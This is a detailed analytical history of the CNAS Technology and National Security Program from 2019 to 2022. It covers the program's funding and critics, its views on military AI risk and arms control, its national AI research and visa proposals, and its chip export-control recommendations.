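# The CNAS Technology and National Security Program, 2019 to 2022

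## The programme, its people and its view of AI risk

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded it in 2007. It describes itself as independent, nonpartisan and nonprofit. Its Technology and National Security Program studied what AI and other new technologies mean for American security. Between 2019 and 2022 the programme published unusually specific proposals for competing with China, down to which machines the United States and its allies should keep out of Chinese chip factories. Some of the same people also wrote about the dangers of military competition in AI.

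Paul Scharre became the programme's director in July 2017. Announcing the appointment for CNAS, Urwitz (2017) described the programme's focus as AI, autonomy and other emerging technologies. Scharre had been an Army Ranger and then a Pentagon official, where he led the group that drafted the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. In April 2021 CNAS made him vice president and director of studies, in charge of research across the think tank (CNAS, 2021). Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer who had also worked at an AI start-up, had been a senior fellow since 2019 and took over the programme in June 2021 (*Martijn Rasser Named Director of the Technology and National Security Program*, 2021). By April 2023 he had left and was managing director of Datenna, an open-source intelligence company, according to a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.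 Megan Lamberth, an associate fellow, wrote on arms control with Scharre. She and Ainikki Riikonen also contributed to a large CNAS report on China in 2019.

The programme mainly produced reports with recommendations, usually addressed to a named recipient such as Congress, the White House or the Commerce Department. It also held public events, including a CNAS panel in March 2021 on how rival militaries might reduce the risks of AI. Rasser was executive director of the AI Task Force, which examined how the United States should respond to the security challenges of AI. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Sarah Sewall of the technology investor IQT co-chaired it. The CNAS membership list of August 2021 includes people from OpenAI, Google, Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Booz Allen, as well as many academics. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so "the programme's view" is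 shorthand for what a handful of people wrote under their own names.

Their first large AI report, CNAS's *The American AI Century*, came out in December 2019. The Trump administration had issued an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI that February. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, had published its interim report in November. China had declared that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Much of the argument in Washington was about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The policy tool under discussion was export controls, which are legal rules that ban sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so.

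### Money and moves into government

CNAS received funding from defence contractors, large companies, governments and foundations. The website InfluenceWatch, in *Center for a New American Security*, reports that it received $6,665,000 from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, as well as $3,985,000 from the US government and $2,805,001 from foreign governments. These figures cover CNAS as a whole and do not show how much went to the technology programme.

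Funding for the AI work is easier to trace. Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the project on AI and international stability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended $400,352 in September 2018 for outreach on technological risk led by Richard Danzig, who had written a CNAS report on losing control of military technology. It recommended another $116,744 for Scharre's projects in October 2020. It also gave $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on military AI, and a planning grant of $24,350. A much larger grant came in July 2022, after most of the reports discussed here had been published. Good Ventures lists it as $5,149,398 over three years for AI policy and governance, a figure revised in April 2024.

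Several CNAS authors went on to serve under Joe Biden. The clearest examples come from *Rising to the China Challenge* (Ratner, Kliman and colleagues, 2019), an independent assessment that Congress had required by law and to which Lamberth and Riikonen contributed. Scharre and Rasser were among its thirteen main authors. Another main author, Peter Harrell, became senior director for international economics at the National Security Council. Axios also reported that Kurt Campbell would run the council's largest regional team. Elizabeth Rosenberg went to the Treasury. In Responsible Statecraft, Brett Heinz's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) listed at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in the administration. At least five of them had co-written a 2019 report to Congress, evidently *Rising to the China Challenge*.

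Heinz was also a critic. He and Erica Jung had just published a study of conflicts of interest at CNAS for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Current Affairs' *The Insidious Influence of the Arms Industry on Foreign Policy* (2021) cited the study as evidence that CNAS research served its donors. The group's press release, *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021), gives two main examples. In 2018 a CNAS report suggested that the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers. It did not disclose that their maker, Northrop Grumman, was among CNAS's largest donors and stood to gain $33 billion to $49 billion in sales. The United Arab Emirates also paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the rules on drone exports. Parts of that study reappeared in a public report that urged looser rules and did not mention the payment. A third case is closer to technology policy. According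 to Responsible Statecraft (2020), a CNAS report on procurement recommended private venture investment and named the venture arms of Boeing and Lockheed Martin without disclosing that both companies were donors.

CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions, follows an intellectual independence policy for all research and lists its donors online. This does not fully answer the complaint, because a reader of a bomber study would not learn from the list which donor makes the bomber. The critics showed that disclosures were missing, but not that funding had changed any conclusions, and Heinz himself asked whether companies fund CNAS because they already agree with it. The programme's 2021 papers on military AI do name their funders.

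### Misuse, accident and structural risk

*The American AI Century* distinguishes three sources of danger. Misuse means that individuals or groups use AI systems unethically. The report's gravest example is Xinjiang, where the Chinese government uses facial recognition gates to decide which Uyghurs may pass through a neighbourhood and which to detain. An accident happens when an AI system behaves unexpectedly and does harm, as when a self-driving car that copes well on most roads causes a fatal crash in a situation a human driver would have handled easily. Structural risk arises when AI changes the incentives of states or firms in harmful ways, for example by leading them to race to develop the technology first and take shortcuts on safety.

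That last example is awkward for the report, which is a plan for staying ahead. In the foreword, Work calls for a response like the country's to earlier technology competitions "such as the space race". The report's case for leadership is roughly that countries will use AI in ways that reflect their values, and authoritarian governments already use it for repression. The United States has the influence to set an example, and if it agrees on rules with other democracies, more countries will follow and the rest will come under pressure. On this view, leadership in the technology lets Washington shape the norms for its use.

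The weak step in the report's argument is the inference that other countries will follow American norms if the United States leads in AI. The report's best evidence is that the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and that an advisory board had drafted ethical principles for the Pentagon. Neither of these achievements of diplomacy and drafting obviously depended on a technical lead, and neither shows that a rival would accept American norms because the United States had better systems.

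Another objection is that the race itself does the damage. Pascal and Hwang made a version of this argument in Foreign Policy (2019), the same month as the CNAS report, objecting to talk of an "AI arms race" with China and calling for a mix of competition and cooperation. That spring, Scharre had argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from believing they were in a race, because that belief would lead all of them to rush unsafe AI into use. *The American AI Century* concedes in a single sentence that this could happen. Its recommendations on norms cover American example, allies and human rights, but include almost nothing on what Washington might agree with Beijing.

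### Scharre on the arms race

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gave a fuller answer. He starts with the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, at more than 10 percent a year against a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Had the Pentagon doubled that in a year, its total spending would have risen by less than one percent. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

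Scharre describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. He sees two ways this could leave everyone worse off.

One risk is speed. If machines decide faster than people, each military has a reason to automate more of its operations to keep pace, until commanders can no longer control escalation or stop the fighting. Something similar has happened in financial markets during "flash crashes", when automated trading sends prices suddenly up or down. But a regulator can force a market to halt trading, while no authority above states can force them to stop fighting.

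The other is what Scharre calls a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field systems before testing them properly. His main evidence is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members. The example shows that a military will cut tests under pressure, but the V-22's managers were hurrying to meet a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was about to field a better tiltrotor. It remains a reasonable guess that foreign competition would create the same kind of pressure.

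Scharre first recommends that the Pentagon build proper processes to test and validate AI. A 2019 RAND assessment had found its testing and validation "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". He says the Pentagon should also publicise this work, because visible spending on testing is a more credible signal than a speech. Officials should stop talking about an arms race, since such talk gives other militaries a reason to hurry. He wants to change how states compete, but he expressly rejects holding back from AI. He thinks rigorous testing produces better weapons as well as safer ones.

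This reply is fair when the competitors are armed forces, which want weapons that work, but it leaves out the companies that develop most AI. Scharre briefly mentions that commercial rivalry may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots, but his remedies are for defence ministries. The programme's national strategy, by contrast, was meant to speed up the whole American AI sector.

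### Confidence-building measures

Scharre wrote CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct fellow of the programme. The paper lists confidence-building measures that rival states might take together, such as notification, transparency and monitoring, to avoid a war neither side wants. The model is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to regulate dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. Horowitz and Scharre offered the measures as ideas for study and did not advocate any of them.

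| Measure | What states would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Agree on written principles for military AI | Talks may collapse over details; a state that holds back is exposed if others cheat |
| Openness about testing | Publish how they test military AI, without technical secrets | Adversaries may learn to field more reliable weapons |
| Shared civilian safety research | Let scientists from rival countries work together | The knowledge carries over to military systems |
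| Autonomous incidents agreement | Set rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft | Rules fail if breaking them pays |
| Marking | Signal a system's degree of autonomy with lights, paint or radio | Others may misread the signal, or the sender may lie |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of agreed zones | The riskiest areas are those where territorial claims conflict |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Rule out any automatic trigger | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want one |

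The incidents agreement is the most developed proposal. Most limits on AI are hard to check because nobody can see from outside what software a drone runs. But other navies can see how an autonomous ship behaves, so a rule about behaviour can work. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that a state could start alone by declaring that its autonomous vessels will fire only if fired upon. If every state did the same, no autonomous vessel would fire first. Both writers acknowledge the limits of such agreements, since the United States and China already had agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, and the incidents continued.

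On nuclear weapons, they considered commitments to keep every launch decision under human control and to put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft that return to base. A serious objection to the first is that an automatic "dead hand", which retaliates if a country's leaders are killed, may ease the pressure on those leaders to strike early on an ambiguous warning. But a malfunction in such a system could start a nuclear war with no human involved.

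Some of this has since happened. In February 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text much like the code of conduct. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step included a means of verification, and others had also been proposing both ideas, so only part of the credit belongs to the CNAS paper. The incidents agreement, the markings and the off-limits areas appear not to have been adopted. Work on the subject continues, and Horowitz (2026) cites a 2025 guidance report from an international commission on military AI and a CNAS study of AI and nuclear weapons from the same year. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* again presents confidence-building measures as a way to make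 military AI safer.

### Arms control

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022; journal version Lamberth and Scharre, 2023, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*), Scharre and Lamberth considered limits on what states may build, which confidence-building measures do not impose. They derived two tests from historical cases. A limit is desirable to states when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. It is feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it and check on one another, and few of them need to agree. States have largely given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons, though more inhumane, are decisive in war.

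AI does badly on feasibility. "No gas" is a rule that any soldier can understand, whereas "no AI" would be like a pledge in the 1890s to fight without industry. Scharre and Lamberth therefore dismiss a general ban and look to narrow limits on particular uses. Verification is the hard part, and they examine four approaches:

- Inspectors could examine the software, but a state could update it as soon as they left.
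- A treaty could restrict what is visible, for instance by banning all small armed drones whether or not they are autonomous. This is easier to check, at the price of giving up more than the states were worried about.
- States could regulate how systems behave, which does nothing for uses that nobody outside can observe, such as AI in nuclear command.
- They could control the chips, provided that only a few suppliers make them.

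The fourth approach connects this work with the programme's proposals on chip exports. Controls that keep chip production concentrated would make later limits on AI easier to enforce. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that a country cut off from chips will try harder to make its own, so the controls might end up spreading production capacity.

### What the programme left out

The programme said very little about alignment, the problem of making highly capable AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The accidents it warned of came from brittle systems, which fail when conditions change or testing is inadequate. The loss of control it feared was a war moving too fast for commanders who had handed decisions to machines under pressure from rivals. Its papers cite technical research on AI safety and call for more of it, but mainly to make systems reliable. In 2019 Scharre wrote in Foreign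 Affairs that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans.

That view was common in Washington at the time, and defensible for the systems militaries were then buying. As a result, the programme's reports contained no argument about whether an American lead would be safe if the leading systems were hard to control. CNAS took up the subject later. Good Ventures lists a follow-up grant of $8,324,325 for AI policy and governance. Founders Pledge, in *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection*, describes a $156,770 grant to improve how the US government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI, and gives insufficient alignment as one of the reasons.

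## A national strategy for AI, and then for all technology

The executive order of February 2019 directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their budgets but set no amounts. Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen, with Scharre, wrote CNAS's *The American AI Century* later that year to turn the order into budgets and tasks. Their 25 recommendations are grouped under seven headings.

| Heading | Number | Main proposals |
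|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 3 | $25 billion a year in federal money, tax incentives, joint research with other countries |
| Talent | 5 | Science education, university grants, more visas |
| Illicit technology transfer | 3 | Cyber defence for small firms, visa screening for espionage, closer work with universities |
| Hardware | 5 | Cheaper computing for researchers, export controls on chipmaking machines, support for chip factories |
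| Norms | 3 | American example, agreement with allies, limits on exports that aid repression |
| Government readiness | 4 | Hiring, agency budgets, modern IT, a definition of AI |
| Standards and measurement | 2 | A federal subcommittee, a permanent watch on AI progress |

Many of the proposals are modest. One would revive a board that the FBI disbanded in 2018, where universities and security officials had discussed espionage. The proposals on research funding and foreign talent are much more ambitious.

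### The $25 billion target

By CNAS's figures, about $4 billion went to unclassified defence research on AI in fiscal 2020 and nearly $1 billion to civilian research. Rasser and his co-authors wanted a total of $25 billion by fiscal 2025, a fivefold increase, or about 38 percent a year. At that rate, the budget would grow by $1.9 billion in the first year and almost $7 billion in the last. Spending over the five years would total about $73 billion, compared with $25 billion if the budget stayed flat.

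*The American AI Century* argues that $25 billion for AI research was affordable because it was less than 19 percent of the unclassified research money in the president's 2020 request. AI's share at the time was under 4 percent, so unless the total grew, other fields would have had to give up about 15 percent of the research budget. The paper cites as a precedent the $18.1 billion increase that the White House requested for defence research in fiscal 2019. But that increase was spread across all defence research, while AI alone would have had to absorb a similar sum. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and proposes a phased increase to give agencies time to plan.

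They also call the target modest in relative terms, comparing it with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost $23 billion in 2018 dollars over five years, or $4.6 billion a year, and Apollo cost $288.1 billion over 13 years, or about $22 billion a year. (The $37.7 billion a year that they also quote is for the whole of NASA.) The AI target was higher than Apollo's average and more than five times the Manhattan Project's, so it is hard to call modest. Both projects also had a single goal with a clear end point, which basic research in AI lacks. And Apollo had no private counterpart, whereas five American technology companies spent $80.5 billion on research of all kinds in 2018. Rasser and his co-authors answer that federal money should go to risky basic science that companies have little reason to fund. That is a good argument for federal spending, but not for a particular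 amount.

The report also could not base its $25 billion target for AI on China's spending because, as it acknowledges, Beijing publishes no complete annual figures. Only announcements were available, such as multi-year funds of about $15 billion in two Chinese cities and plans for a $2 billion research park in Beijing. The figures for research of all kinds are firmer. The American share of world research spending fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2016, and federal research spending fell from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to 0.7 percent in 2018. These declines support a larger federal research budget in general, but they don't establish that AI needs $25 billion, and the report does not derive that number from a list of research needs either.

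### Visas for AI researchers

More than half of the top AI talent in the United States was foreign, according to CNAS. Technology companies relied mainly on the H-1B, a temporary work visa that an employer must sponsor. The annual cap had been 85,000 since 2005, including 20,000 places for people with graduate degrees. Applications peaked at 236,000 in 2017. The denial rate for new applicants also rose, from 6 percent in fiscal 2015 to 32 percent in fiscal 2019.

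Rasser and his co-authors asked Congress to raise the cap and remove it for people with advanced degrees. They wanted a simpler process and a reserved share for small firms, because companies like Amazon and Google could handle the cost and paperwork more easily than start-ups. They also asked the Labor Department to add AI specialists to Schedule A, its list of occupations with too few American workers. Employers could then skip the first step in sponsoring someone for permanent residence.

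Their most original idea was a new visa in three phases:

1. A foreign student gains a place on an approved AI-related graduate course, passes vetting by the FBI and the State Department, and commits to ten years of AI work in the United States after graduating. The student visa then lasts for the whole course.
2. On graduating, the student receives a conditional green card for ten years and may work for any American employer, without a sponsor.
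3. After nine years of employment, the worker may apply for permanent residence or citizenship, which the government grants once the ten years are complete.

The freedom to change jobs is the main attraction, since a worker who needs a sponsor cannot easily leave to start a company. In return, students would have to commit for ten years to a field that may change a great deal in that time. The proposal does not specify what happens to someone who loses a job or changes fields in year six. It might also have gained fewer people than it seems, because Rasser and his co-authors expected it to attract students who were already inclined to stay, and by their own figures nearly 87 percent of Chinese doctoral students between 2005 and 2015 planned to do so. If the shortage of work visas was driving graduates away, lifting the H-1B cap was the more direct remedy.

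The report cites more than 300,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs and a forecast shortfall of over two million workers across science and engineering, but concedes that the country's shortage of AI specialists is hard to quantify. Its security proposals also work against its aim of recruiting foreign talent. Consular officials could refuse visas on signs of espionage risk, which might include funding from the Chinese government. The intent was to avoid profiling Chinese students, but broad screening would inevitably fall hardest on them, and they were one of the groups the strategy was meant to attract.

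### Standards, a definition and early warning

The proposals on standards would have cost less. CNAS called for a permanent subcommittee under the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The White House science office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would co-chair it. Its members would work out how to measure whether AI systems are safe and reliable, and recommend which tests companies could run themselves and which the government should run. They would also write guidelines on assessing risk.

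Rasser and his co-authors thought the tests would need review at least every five years, but their own example suggests that this was too slow. AI systems had already reached top scores on GLUE, a language test from New York University, and the university had built a harder one to replace it.

They also wanted a single federal definition of AI, partly so that the government could track its own spending. They warned that agencies told to favour AI without new money might just relabel existing projects. They also proposed permanent horizon scanning, in which officials and outside experts meet regularly to look for early signs of breakthroughs and report to policymakers. They expected this to work best on narrow questions where secret information helps, such as progress in controlling autonomous drones.

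### One strategy for every technology

A week before Biden took office, Rasser and Lamberth extended the approach to all technology in CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021). Washington had separate strategies for AI, quantum science and 5G, they argued, and the Trump administration's overall technology strategy of October 2020 had no means of enforcement. 5G was their cautionary example. Beijing had prepared for it years before Washington, and the Chinese company Huawei had won a large share of the world market. They proposed a national technology strategy, meaning one framework to plan, carry out and update all of the government's technology policies. It had four pillars:

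- **Promote:** raise federal research spending from about 0.7 percent of GDP to at least 2 percent by 2030, admit more skilled immigrants, and give researchers shared computing power and data.
- **Protect:** use export controls, investment screening and more secure supply chains to keep existing advantages.
- **Partner:** work with allies, including through a new technology alliance.
- **Plan:** review the priorities regularly, because forecasts about technology are often wrong.

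The research target is much larger than the earlier one for AI. In an economy of about $21 trillion, an extra 1.3 percent of GDP is roughly $270 billion a year.

Rasser and Lamberth did not think the United States could lead in everything, so they sorted technologies into four classes. In leading-edge fields, the country must have the most advanced capabilities in the world. They put AI and microelectronics here because so much else depends on them, and quantum computing because a breakthrough could change the whole field. In world-class fields, the country should be among the best. In fast-follower fields, it can let others go first and then spend on whatever looks promising. The over-the-horizon class covers basic research across all disciplines, to guard against surprises.

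Biotechnology shows how hard it is to sort technologies into these categories. Rasser and Lamberth suggest it as a world-class field, in which the United States would compete broadly and have a few special strengths. But they also reserve the leading edge for technologies where breakthroughs could be "game-changers", and in CNAS's *Reboot* (2022) they and two colleagues cited biotechnology as an example when discussing the fields with the greatest disruptive potential. By that standard, the United States should aim to lead. Treating biotechnology as a fast-follower field would save money, but American companies might then depend on foreign patents and factories. Its most speculative science would qualify for over-the-horizon funding whichever category it was placed in.

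Rasser and Lamberth could reply that regular reviews allow a technology to change class. But they name no fast-follower technologies, the class in which the government would have to accept not being among the best at the start.

### Who would run it

In CNAS's *Trust the Process* (2021), Loren DeJonge Schulman and Riikonen found that none of the three White House bodies sharing responsibility for technology was fit to lead. The National Security Council could coordinate agencies but focused mainly on military and diplomatic concerns. The National Economic Council had the economic expertise but was poor at getting decisions carried out. The Office of Science and Technology Policy acted mostly as a technical adviser. Schulman and Riikonen proposed a deputy national security adviser for technology competition, who would report to the heads of all three and have a coordination office as staff.

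Biden had already created a post that joined the National Security Council to the White House science office, and Schulman and Riikonen wanted it to include economic security as well. An official with three superiors might find that none of them would defend the post. Schulman and Riikonen recognised that the arrangement would work only with the president's steady backing.

CNAS's *From Plan to Action* (2021) proposed that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, take charge of protecting technology supply chains. The model was the Treasury, which had brought its work against terrorist finance, including intelligence and enforcement, into one office. Commerce would join the intelligence community, with a firewall to protect its statistical and scientific work. A new centre would combine government statistics with commercial and public information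 on foreign industries, and companies would have to answer regular surveys about their research, capacity and supply risks.

Both reports identify scattered responsibility as a problem, yet together they propose several new offices with similar work. Schulman and Riikonen wanted an analytic hub to follow trends in technology competition. *From Plan to Action* adds the Commerce centre and another under the director of national intelligence, which would also track foreign technology. Better information was a reasonable aim, since companies now do most research and keep much of it secret, but the government may not have needed three new offices to collect it.

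*Reboot*, published in May 2022, began a further series on industrial policy that later covered semiconductors, biotechnology and clean energy. Rasser, Lamberth and their colleagues wanted Biden to explain what winning the competition with China would mean. They wanted the government to measure whether its policies worked, adjust those that didn't, and tolerate more failure in research. They described all this as pragmatic, "not a proposal for a radical overhaul" of the economy. They also asked again for the deputy adviser, which suggests that the White House had not taken up the idea in the year since they first proposed it.

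### Can governments pick winners?

Industrial policy is government action to develop or redirect parts of the economy towards a chosen objective. The best-known objection is that governments choose badly. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Questioning Industrial Policy* (2021) gives two reasons. The first, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that the knowledge needed to allocate resources well is spread across countless people and firms, and no government office can gather it. The second comes from public choice theory, which studies politicians and officials as people with their own interests. Even if they knew the best use of the money, they might send it to the industries with the most votes or the best lobbyists.

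Rasser and Lamberth concede much of this in *Taking the Helm*. They agree with the economist Charles Schultze that governments should not prop up declining industries or direct individual firms. They distinguish this from their own proposal, in which the government would pay for research, education and infrastructure, and set policy on taxes and immigration, while universities and companies competed for the money and decided how to use it. This is a strong reply for basic research. A company cannot capture all the benefits of a scientific discovery, so markets will fund too little basic research even when nobody in government can predict which discoveries will matter.

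It works less well for the rest of the programme. Deciding that AI is leading-edge and telecommunications merely world-class also picks winners, though among technologies instead of firms. ITIF's *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022), from a technology policy think tank, defends that middle position, arguing that the government should identify and support the industries that national security requires without choosing particular companies. This avoids some of the lobbying by individual firms, but officials still need to know which industries will matter. The best answer to Hayek is that market prices do not reflect the risk of depending on a rival for something the military needs.

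The historical evidence for direct intervention is also weaker than it looks. Rasser and Lamberth's main example is SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip firms that received about $870 million over eight years from the Pentagon's research agency, which industry matched. The American share of chip production had fallen from 60 percent to below 40 percent by the late 1980s, but by the mid-1990s the industry was again a world leader. They admit that SEMATECH's exact effect is hard to measure. CNAS's *Rewire* (2022) later concluded that government had played "only a supportive role" in building the American chip industry, mainly by funding science and buying chips for the military.

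The other cases that *Taking the Helm* describes at length, such as Apollo and the early internet, are also successes. The Cato Institute had complained of this, saying that advocates of industrial policy define it loosely, claim successes that do not belong to it and ignore its failures.

The revival of industrial policy began outside CNAS. *Rethinking the American Industrial Policy Debate* traces it to ideas that lost in the 1980s, survived in adapted form under Bill Clinton and returned after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2019, Senator Marco Rubio called for a new industrial policy to counter China.

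### Spending, visas and strategy since

By the official count, the government spent $4.2 billion on AI research in fiscal 2025, about a sixth of the $25 billion target. The *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists $2.36 billion for research mainly about AI and $1.83 billion for AI work within other areas, such as robotics and data analysis.

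Only about $850 million of that is defence research, whereas CNAS's starting figure for 2020 included $4 billion of defence research, so the two counts do not match. The civilian part has more than tripled, to about $3.3 billion, partly because NITRD began counting the National AI Research Institutes in its fiscal 2022 report.

Defence spending is harder to pin down. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, but officials could not immediately list what it covered, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024). Adding all of it to the official count, and ignoring any overlap, gives $6 billion. GovWin IQ's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* puts requests for defence programmes that use AI much higher, at $20.9 billion. With the civilian money, that would nearly reach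 the target, but it includes the full cost of any programme that uses AI at all, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI research. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 put a definition of AI into law, but that does not settle how much of a drone's cost, for example, counts as AI.

The trend since then has been towards using AI more than researching it. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested $2.8 billion for AI research, a third less than the 2025 estimate, though NITRD notes that actual spending tends to exceed requests. The Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

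The growth that did occur cannot safely be credited to CNAS. NITRD says it began tracking AI research because of the 2019 executive order, which came before the CNAS report. The National Security Commission on AI had also listed research money and talent among its priorities a month before CNAS did. In its 2021 final report, the commission asked for even more, $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by fiscal 2026. A bipartisan group of senators adopted that figure in their May 2024 plan for AI.

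Visa policy has moved away from the CNAS proposals. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, which is hardest on the start-ups that CNAS wanted to help. A rule that took effect in February 2026 weighted the visa lottery towards higher-paid jobs, which may favour experienced AI engineers over new graduates. The cap stayed at 85,000. The Biden administration had asked for public comment on adding AI occupations to Schedule A, but did not add them. The security commission had also recommended more visas for scientists, including green cards for everyone who earns a science or engineering doctorate at an American university. Some groups outside government still support recruiting abroad. *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), by the Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass, the Institute for Progress and the New American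 Industrial Alliance Foundation, includes a plan to attract top foreign scientists.

No single strategy for all technology had appeared by July 2023, when Brown (2023) urged a House committee to support one, with investment in research, talent and work with allies. The main federal plan is now America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which NITRD gives as the basis for the 2026 research request. The plan covers research, standards, workforce training and export controls, much as *The American AI Century* did, but many others had proposed the same measures by 2025. Because it covers only AI, it is closer to what CNAS asked for in 2019 than to the broader strategy it proposed in 2021.

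## Chip supply chains and export controls

AI systems run on advanced chips, and no country makes those chips alone. CNAS's *The American AI Century* argues in its hardware chapter that China needed imported machines to develop its own chip industry, so the United States and its allies could hold that industry back by refusing to sell those machines. Under this approach, they could still sell China most finished chips.

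### Who made what in 2019 and 2020

The shares below come from *The American AI Century* and from CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), which followed a year later.

| Step | What happens | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | American firms had about half the world market |
| Equipment | Toolmakers build the machines that fill a fab | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 percent |
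| Materials | Chemical firms supply photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits | A handful of firms in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea made nearly all of them |
| Fabrication | Fabs turn silicon wafers into chips | Taiwan had over 70 percent of the business of foundries that only make other firms' designs |
| Assembly and testing | Plants cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips | Asia had 80 percent of foundries and assembly and testing plants |

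American firms dominated sales of logic chips, which do the computing, while South Korea had two-thirds of the market for memory. China supplied 16 percent of the world's chips but depended heavily on imports.

Lithography tools, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, are the most important chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the newest chips require. Other tools deposit thin layers of material, etch them away or measure the result.

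CNAS's 2019 report puts three countries' share of the equipment market at 90 percent, and its 2020 paper puts the share of a handful of firms in those countries at "nearly two-thirds". Both can be right if the larger figure covers every toolmaker in those countries and the smaller one covers only the biggest. Smaller firms there would then have had about a quarter of the market. The country figure is more useful for export controls because governments issue the licences. Neither figure measures how hard a particular machine is to replace, and EUV machines would be a chokepoint whatever the Dutch share of the whole market.

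### The argument for controlling equipment

The CNAS argument rests on five premises, some of them only implied:

1. China cannot make advanced chips without foreign equipment.
2. A few allied countries supply nearly all of that equipment.
3. China has no other way to get it.
4. The allies will join the controls.
5. Research funding can make up for the toolmakers' lost sales.

CNAS concluded that the allies should restrict chipmaking equipment broadly, but chips only in rare cases, such as sales to Huawei and a few companies linked to the Chinese military. In CNAS's *To Protect America's Edge, Focus on Tech Indigenization* (2020), Rasser argued that a broad ban on chips would not work for long because China could find ordinary chips elsewhere. He added that continued sales would earn American companies money and give China less reason to make its own chips.

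China depended on foreign tools in 2019 but has since become less dependent. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis of a bill in Congress, judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and too few. Lithography is the exception. The concentration of suppliers has changed less, at least for the machines that China still cannot make.

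The assumption that China had no other route is weaker, because Chinese fabs already make advanced chips with imported machines, which ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron continue to service. Unauthorised vendors also sell spare parts. A fab without EUV can expose each layer several times on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which costs more but prints finer patterns than the machines were designed for. A ban on new machines therefore takes years to have its full effect.

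CNAS acknowledged that toolmakers would lose sales. Chinese fabs accounted for much of the equipment industry's recent growth, and toolmakers used those profits to fund research. CNAS proposed supporting American fabs and spending more federal money on research into new chips. But the report did not estimate the sales at stake, and American subsidies would do little for ASML or Tokyo Electron. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch and Japanese governments would be giving up business to preserve an American lead, so their participation was the least certain of the five premises.

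### *Rethinking Export Controls*

The 2020 paper is much more sceptical of export controls in general. The United States had designed its rules when it dominated world research, which it no longer did. The paper lists six unintended consequences:

- American firms lose sales while they wait for licences, and small firms may stop making controlled products.
- Foreign companies remove American parts from their products. In October 2020 ASML's chief executive said the firm was looking at non-American measuring tools.
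- Foreign competitors take the business. Some advertise satellites free of parts covered by American arms-export rules, and often charge more for them.
- Joint research suffers. In 2005 British officials seriously considered leaving the F-35 fighter programme, partly over access to technical data.
- The target country tries harder to make the technology itself.
- Companies cannot plan. The chipmaker Micron was waiting for export licences while some of its American competitors decided they needed none and kept selling.

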